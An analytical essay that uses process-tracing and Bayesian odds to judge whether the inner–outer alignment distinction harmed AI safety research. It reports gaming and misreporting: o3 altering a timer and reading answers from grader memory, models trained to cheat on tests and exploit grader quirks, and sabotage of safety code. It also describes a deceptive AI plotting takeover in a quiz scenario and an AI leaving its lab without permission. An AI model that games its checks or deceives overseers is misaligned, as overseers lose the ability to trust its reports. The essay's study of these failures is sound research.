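Political scientists often have to explain something that happened only once, such as why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the crises after 1945. One of their methods is process tracing, in which they search the record of a single case for signs of the steps by which a cause would have produced its effect. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, explains four tests for this method and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer.

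Failing a hoop test rules out a claim, but passing doesn't prove it. One suspect in the story, Simpson, carried something that could have been the murder weapon. If a murderer would have needed such a weapon, Simpson remains a suspect, and so might many other people. An obvious hoop test for a charge of misdirection is whether researchers adopted the framework before they began to neglect the better approach. The claim that Palmer's 1954 study turned researchers away from bacteria as a cause of ulcers fails this test, because most of them had already turned away.

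In a smoking-gun test, by contrast, finding the evidence would nearly prove the claim, but failing to find it means little. An example would be a report from the time in which a referee rejected a proposal only because it didn't fit the framework, when the approach later succeeded with no new technology. Most people who pass over an idea never write down why, so a critic may find no such report even if the framework did great harm.

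The other two tests are the weakest and the strongest. Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes a claim slightly more or less plausible. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. A single piece of evidence rarely does that in social science, but several weaker pieces together sometimes can.

Which test a clue belongs to depends on what the investigator assumes. Suppose a suspect, Simpson, is timid, and the killer struck a savage blow. An investigator who thinks a timid man could never do that will rule him out, while one who thinks it merely unlikely will suspect him a little less. Mahoney says that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straws in the wind when there is considerable doubt about them. A memoir written 20 years later would be a much weaker substitute for the referee's report.

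The table uses invented probabilities to show how the tests differ. Each of the last two columns gives the factor by which to multiply the odds that the framework did harm.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the framework did harm | Chance if the field outgrew it | Effect of finding it | Effect of not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 55% | 45% | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | × 1.6 | × 0.13 |
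| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | × 20 | × 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | × 95 | × 0.05 |

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) recommends working directly with the probabilities instead of using the four names, because evidence can have any strength in between.

### A Bayesian example

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which says how much a finding should change someone's confidence in a claim:

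odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if the framework did harm, divided by its probability if the field outgrew the framework. A ratio above 1 is evidence of harm, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

Suppose a critic starts with even odds, which means a 50% probability of harm, and then learns three things. All the numbers are invented.

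1. A former user of the framework recalls rejecting an approach because of it, and the approach later worked. This is three times as likely if the framework did harm, so the ratio is 3.
2. The successor reuses many of the framework's concepts. This is half as likely if the framework did harm, so the ratio is 1/2.
3. A researcher reports that work sped up once her group dropped the framework. The ratio is 2.

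The odds are 1 × 3 × 1/2 × 2 = 3, or 3 to 1 in favour of harm, a probability of 75%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each finding adds something new. Suppose the former user in the first finding and the researcher in the third are the same person. If she has turned against the framework, she may well blame it for both the lost approach and her group's slow work, whatever happened. After hearing the first story, the critic should hardly be surprised by the second. Fairfield and Charman ask how likely each finding is given the hypothesis *and the evidence already counted*. If the second story adds nothing, its ratio becomes 1, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the probability of harm falls to 60%. That probability would rise if dated records of the group's output confirmed that the work had sped up.

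Fairfield and Charman also warn against comparing a claim with its bare denial, because a claim can be false in many ways. In their example, the police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove is much weaker evidence against A if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, than if the only other suspect is a stranger. Similarly, a framework that did no harm may have helped the field, or it may have made no difference because people would have done the same work under another name.

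Adding a third hypothesis, that the distinction made no difference, lowers the probability of harm from 75% to 67%. This assumes that the three hypotheses start out equally probable, and that each of the three findings is as likely under the new hypothesis as under whichever of the other two makes that finding less likely. The final weights are then 6 for harm, 2 for outgrown and 1 for no difference, so harm is still three times as probable as outgrown.

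### Where the ratios come from

The main objection to this method is that nobody measured the ratios. Someone judged a researcher's story to be three times as likely if the framework did harm, but another person could have said twice or five times. Fairfield and Charman concede that such numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". The arithmetic can make a guess look like a measurement, and small errors multiply. If each of the three ratios in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 47% to 91%.

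Defenders of the method reply that people make these judgements anyway. Anyone who reads the same three findings and says that the framework "probably" did harm has already weighed them, without showing how. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett, 2022) credits this point to the political scientist Macartan Humphreys. Fairfield and Charman add that written ratios show exactly where two people disagree. They also suggest reporting the ratios without a final probability, so that readers can start from their own odds.

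The reply doesn't make the numbers more accurate, but it is a good reason to write them down. Suppose a defender of the framework accepts the critic's starting odds and the ratios for the second and third findings, but gives the first finding a ratio of 1 because he thinks people who leave a framework tell stories of lost opportunities whether or not it did harm. His probability of harm is 50%, compared with the critic's 75%, and the whole difference comes from his judgement about this kind of testimony. They can investigate that judgement by asking people who left frameworks that both sides agree were useful, and counting how many tell the same kind of story.

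## Applying the tests to the inner–outer distinction

There is much less evidence on the inner–outer distinction than on amyloid, where anyone can count trials and grants. The evidence consists mainly of an informal quiz, some dated essays and interviews, and experiments on what training does to a model, and much of it comes from people who had already taken a side.

### Shah's quiz

In 2022 Shah gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers two scenarios and asked them to classify each as outer misalignment, inner misalignment or ambiguous. In both, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Programmers check each change and merge the useful ones, and the system gets a reward for every merge. The programmers never misjudge a change during training. Once deployed, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging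 changes that add useless lines of code.

The first scenario stops there. The second adds that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes to seem helpful, while already planning to take over the world.

A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second one inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is one way the first could have happened. Anyone who thinks the added detail makes the failure inner should have said that the first description didn't include enough information to classify it.

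Suppose 12 people took the quiz, 7 called the first scenario outer and 11 called the second inner. At least 6 of them must have made the mistake of giving both answers, since 7 and 11 add up to 18, which is 6 more than 12. But with so small a sample, even a random one in which 6 people were inconsistent, the true share in the whole field could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

Shah's main guess is that people label a failure according to what its description emphasizes. The first scenario describes training and behaviour, which sounds outer, while the second describes what the system is thinking, which sounds inner. Most failures involve both a training process and thinking that leads to a bad result, so labelling them this way can't separate inner failures from outer ones. He also suspects that some people use "inner" to mean that the system deceives its overseers.

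The answers could be more sensible than they look. Someone might think the first scenario is 99% likely to be an outer failure and round up to certainty. But that person would have to give the deceptive story at most a 1% chance, and Shah expected most researchers to find it fairly plausible. One reader objected that the second scenario doesn't specify that the system's goal is still merged changes, so people may have pictured a system that sought power for other reasons. Shah answered that nobody had mentioned this when he showed them the inconsistency. The format may also have misled people, because after a first question that looks like a standard outer failure, they may expect the next one to be inner.

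Another researcher applied one rule to both failures and called them inner, because the programmers never rewarded anything they didn't want. So it is possible to apply the terms consistently, but the people who took the quiz seem to have switched rules between questions.

Shah's quiz had no control group. Researchers might be just as inconsistent when asked to sort failures into "bad feedback" and "bad generalization", which would suggest that the problem is sorting quickly rather than the terms "inner" and "outer". They also changed their minds quickly after discussion, and Shah was much less sure that they would be confused if they had time to think. A research project gives people months to think. The quiz is therefore moderate evidence that experts apply the terms inconsistently at first sight, and almost no evidence that anyone chose a worse project as a result.

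### Early doubts

Several of the distinction's leading users questioned it before Turner and Pope criticized it in 2022, which is evidence against the claim that it closed people's minds.

In 2020, only a year after the 2019 paper, Ngo advised researchers to worry less about what the extreme optima of an objective function look like. Turner's essay quotes this advice, which is a good part of Turner's case against robust grading. Hubinger's 2020 comparison rated every proposal on outer and inner alignment, but in 2021 he proposed training stories, which can describe a plan that uses neither.

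Christiano's doubts went further. In December 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that he pictured the approaches to alignment as a tree, with several routes to a good outcome and several things that must go right on each route. On some routes, researchers can call certain steps outer alignment and others inner alignment, but on other routes the terms aren't useful. He guessed that the eventual solution would not divide along this line, or along either of two similar ones he discussed.

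Christiano also described how the distinction could do harm. A researcher who works only on the outer half has to assume that the system will adopt whatever objective the developers train it on. He called this kind of assumption "some sort of magical ingredient", because it is about the algorithm the researcher is supposed to be designing. Someone who relies on such an assumption will drift towards plans that depend heavily on it. Christiano preferred to make assumptions about the world outside the algorithm, for example that no single decision can do much damage. If that is true and the reward is good enough, developers can let the system make mistakes, add those mistakes to the training data and keep retraining it. He could then study the reward by itself without assuming anything about the system's inner goals.

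Christiano didn't expect future systems to contain one tidy objective either. He imagined a "very fragmented, crazy mind", in which many parts of a network could count as beliefs and many others as optimizing for something. He thought human minds were probably similar. This view is close to shard theory, and he described it a year before Turner's essay.

These doubts are good evidence that some researchers could see past the distinction. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the field, since Ngo, Hubinger and Christiano were among the people who had thought about the distinction most. Turner reports that when he explained the chisel view, other alignment researchers often treated it as a peculiarity of shard theory instead of a description of how training works. But one reader of his essay, who had only ever used outer and inner alignment as a checklist for finding faults in a proposal,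 was astonished to learn that people treated them as separate problems to solve. Nobody has counted how many researchers used the distinction in each way.

### Whether the distinction closed off options

The charge that a framework misdirected research fails if the neglect it is blamed for came first. Turner's complaint about the search for a safe objective does poorly on this test. When Hubinger compared the 11 safety proposals in 2020, he wrote that earlier work had mostly looked at single proposals or concentrated on outer alignment at the expense of inner alignment. By his account, people were looking for the right objective before anyone called it outer alignment, and he meant his comparison partly to correct the balance. The distinction didn't start that search, though it may have made it look like a well-defined half of the problem.

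Pope's complaint is stronger, because the 2019 paper did a lot to spread the assumption he objects to, that designers should avoid inner alignment failures. But neither he nor Turner names a group that was studying which failures produce good values before 2019 and then stopped, so at most the distinction kept people from starting that work.

The best evidence would be a dated document in which somebody rejected a workable approach because it failed outer or inner alignment. Turner's essay offers two candidates. The first is a writer who seemed reluctant to reward an AI for intermediate steps because this changes the reward function, but Turner calls this only "a possible example". The second is a scheme that rewards an AI whenever it makes a person smile. Turner says the scheme is obviously doomed from an outer alignment point of view, whereas on the chisel view nobody yet knows what values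 it would produce. He doesn't claim that the scheme would work, and although people do reject it for the reason he gives, nobody has shown that rejecting it was a mistake.

The discussion where Pope first made his charge, *How are the following for "new, intuitively compelling insights"?*, comes closer to recording a rejection as it happened. Pope suggested that rewarding an AI for helping people during training may be enough to make it want to help people. Another participant doubted that this would hold outside training. They pointed out that humans evolved to like sweet things because sweetness signalled calories, and then invented sweeteners with far fewer calories. A much more powerful AI might similarly replace people with something that better satisfies its learned idea of helping. Pope answered that learned values tend to multiply, and that if even a small fraction of an AI's values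 favoured people, that would probably avoid the worst outcomes. He called the prospects surprisingly good but far from certain.

The participant used the term "inner-misalignment", but their argument was about behaviour in new situations and would be just as strong if nobody had coined the term. They also called Pope's research very interesting and were excited to see where it went. This was ordinary disagreement, and it didn't stop Pope from continuing.

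Researchers also trained systems with rewards that nobody would want a powerful system to maximize, an approach the distinction supposedly excluded. On AXRP, Christiano described his own work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better, a model learns to predict those judgements, and training then rewards behaviour the model predicts people will prefer. He thought better methods existed but valued this one because its main assumption, that the person can recognize the better behaviour, was so clear. So one of the most prominent users of the distinction worked on an imperfect reward years before Turner's essay. This answers only part of Pope's charge, because developers who used human feedback mostly wanted good behaviour and didn't usually set out to learn which flaws in training lead to which values.

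There is some evidence that at least one researcher planned around the demanding version of the distinction. According to Turner, Daniel Ziegler worked with two guarantees in mind. Overseers should be able to grade every training situation that the AI can understand, and the AI should make at least an acceptable decision in every situation it meets after deployment. Turner doubts that any human would meet the second condition. Ziegler's example does not show what he would have worked on without the distinction.

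Pope and Turner lost at most about three years, since the 2019 paper introduced the distinction and both were working on an alternative by 2022. Part of that delay was unavoidable because capable language models were not yet available.

Nobody has counted how much effort researchers put into the inner–outer distinction. Turner's figure of tens of thousands of researcher-hours refers to a related belief about reward.

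### What the chisel view has delivered

Turner had given the chisel view about a year to produce verified insights that depended on it, and his group published an experiment within that time. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Sharma, Turner and colleagues studied a network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly steer the mouse elsewhere by changing the values in those channels.

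The result fits shard theory, which predicts that a trained system will have several goals that become active in different circumstances. It is much harder to say that the result depended on the chisel view, since many people were looking inside networks for other reasons. The network came from the same study as the CoinRun agent, whose designers were investigating failures much like those in the 2019 paper. Turner's group was therefore building on work that the older framework had encouraged, which is more typical of an outgrown framework than of a harmful one.

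Opinion on shard theory itself stayed divided. In an annual review of posts from 2022, one reader called Turner's essay the most important piece on it because of its implications for alignment research. Another had heard that some people considered the theory a dead end, and didn't know whether anyone was still working on it. The later experiments relevant to this dispute mostly test the more modest chisel claim, that the same reward can teach different things.

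In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Normally a model learns both habits. But when the researchers added an instruction to speak Spanish to every training example, then removed it after training, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. The training answers were the same in both cases.

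The standard loss function explains this. When a model gives probability p to the choice it is being trained to make, the loss pushes up that choice's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it. The push is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about 20 times weaker. Because the instruction already makes the model answer in Spanish, training does little to change its usual language.

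Wichers, Ebtekar, Azarbal and colleagues published the same idea in the same month, October 2025, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on code that passed the tests provided but failed on other inputs. If the training prompts explicitly asked for such code, the models were less likely to write it when later prompts did not ask for it. The method worked in four settings and did little damage to the models' useful skills.

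The most important test used Anthropic's own training environments for coding. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on its programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

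The reward in this experiment was wrong by any standard, yet the researchers made the model much safer without correcting it. This counts against the view that researchers must find the right reward before doing anything else, and it is the kind of result Turner's argument would lead them to look for. But Hubinger, who invented the distinction, co-wrote the paper, so the distinction evidently did not keep him from working on the idea. The method is also limited, because a model that cheats 99% of the time still fails at its task.

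Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues, including Turner, tested a related method called recontextualization in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (2025). They had models write answers to prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained them on those answers as though the prompts had permitted it. The models became less likely to flatter users, lie to them or write special code to pass faulty tests, even though the training signal still favoured some bad answers.

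Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner also produced the opposite effect in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They encouraged a model to cheat, threw away every answer in which it cheated, and trained it on the honest answers with the encouragement removed. The model cheated more afterwards. The reasoning in its honest answers had mentioned cheating more than usual, and training had apparently strengthened that reasoning along with the answers.

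Turner anticipates this in his essay with a thought experiment. A well-meaning AI wrongly believes that someone is dying outside the laboratory and goes out to help without permission. Its trainers penalize it for leaving to teach it obedience, but they may also make it care less about dying people.

Both sides can claim some of these findings. Someone who uses the inner–outer distinction can call the perfect-labels result an inner failure, because the model learned the wrong thing from correct feedback. The chisel view also suggests looking at the reasoning that training reinforced. The inoculation results favour the chisel view more clearly, but they don't contradict the 2021 definitions, which describe one kind of plan without ruling out others.

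Even Turner, who had dropped the distinction by 2022, needed about three more years to reach results like these. If the whole field had dropped it in 2019, the results might have come sooner, but it is hard to believe they would have come by 2022. Two overlapping communities of researchers arrived at inoculation prompting at about the same time, so shard theory was probably not the only route to it.

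### Whether trained models pursue high scores

Turner argued that trained agents probably won't mainly seek reward. If he is wrong, a score that a capable system can't exploit becomes much more important, and so does the outer alignment work he criticized.

In June 2025 METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of machine-learning research tasks. For example, it altered the timer that measured its program's speed, or found the correct answer in the grader's memory and returned it. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). One important difference was that o3 could usually see how the scoring worked on the research tasks. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user would want this kind of cheating, and it answered no every time.

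This shows that the model was not simply confused about the task, but not that it wants reward. On the chisel view, training rewarded cheating often enough to leave a strong habit of cheating when the model sees a scoring program. The low rate of cheating on other tasks seems to support this view, but a system that cared only about its score would produce the same pattern, because it too would cheat only where it saw a way to.

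The inner–outer distinction doesn't settle the question either. To classify o3's cheating as an inner or outer failure, we would need to know whether OpenAI had rewarded cheating during training. METR could not inspect o3's training data, so nobody outside OpenAI could classify the failure, and OpenAI might have found both kinds.

A better test would change what the model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. A system that pursues scores should change its behaviour to suit its new beliefs, while one that acts from habit should mostly behave as before. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model documents about quirks in the programs that score AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited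 other quirks that it had only read about, so a language model can learn to act on its beliefs about what scores well. But the researchers had set out to build such a model, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces score-seeking.

These results make Turner's position somewhat weaker than it looked in 2022. They don't refute his claim that agents probably wouldn't *primarily* optimize reward. But if a model cheats in 30% of runs when it can see the scoring, the scoring process has to be hard to exploit, whatever the model's motives are. Work on better grading was therefore less wasteful than his essay suggests.

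### Present use

Researchers have not abandoned the distinction. At least ten forum posts and comments from 2025 link to Turner's essay, including a December guide to designing reward functions. In June 2025 people were discussing a post whose title asked whether inner alignment was now solved. These links are a skewed sample, since people who use the terms without questioning them have no reason to cite a critique.

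Courses such as MIT's still teach the inner–outer distinction, but some students now also encounter the objections to it. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, published two versions of a strategy curriculum in 2024, and both link to Turner's essay. After reading the essay, a member of Rational Animations, an educational video channel, wrote that the channel would still cover inner and outer alignment but should also cover alternatives.

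Laboratories often make a similar division in other words. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which Shah led, discusses two sources of misalignment. In specification gaming, a system exploits flaws in the feedback it gets. In goal misgeneralization, it learns the wrong goal even though the feedback was right. These closely resemble outer and inner misalignment, but neither requires the system to contain an explicit objective, a condition of the 2019 definition that people often dropped. Researchers can also use both terms without committing to a plan in which developers first find a perfect reward.

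The distinction has lasted best as a pair of names for two kinds of failure. Turner objected much more strongly to its use as a plan than to its use as names, and the 2025 experiments on inoculation and recontextualization give developers a concrete reason to consider other plans. Shah's complaint about sorting failures still applies to the newer names whenever a failure has several causes.

### The five links

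The grades in this table are judgements, and each one applies to the evidence for that link alone.

| Link in the charge | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers adopted the distinction | Courses, Hubinger's 2020 comparison, continued discussion in 2025 | Strong |
| It changed what they believed or chose to do | On beliefs, Shah's quiz and the reactions Turner met when he explained the chisel view. On choices, Ziegler's two guarantees and Turner's possible example of someone avoiding intermediate rewards | Moderate for confusion at first sight, weak for lasting confusion and for choices of project |
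| Effort moved away from other approaches | No count of projects. Christiano worked on imperfect rewards anyway, and people were seeking the right objective before 2019 | Weak, with some evidence against |
| A better use of the effort was available | Inoculation prompting and recontextualization, both from 2025 | Weak for 2019, moderate for the years after capable language models appeared |
| The field made less progress as a result | No comparison of groups that used the distinction with groups that didn't. Turner needed about three years without it to reach his 2025 results | Very weak |
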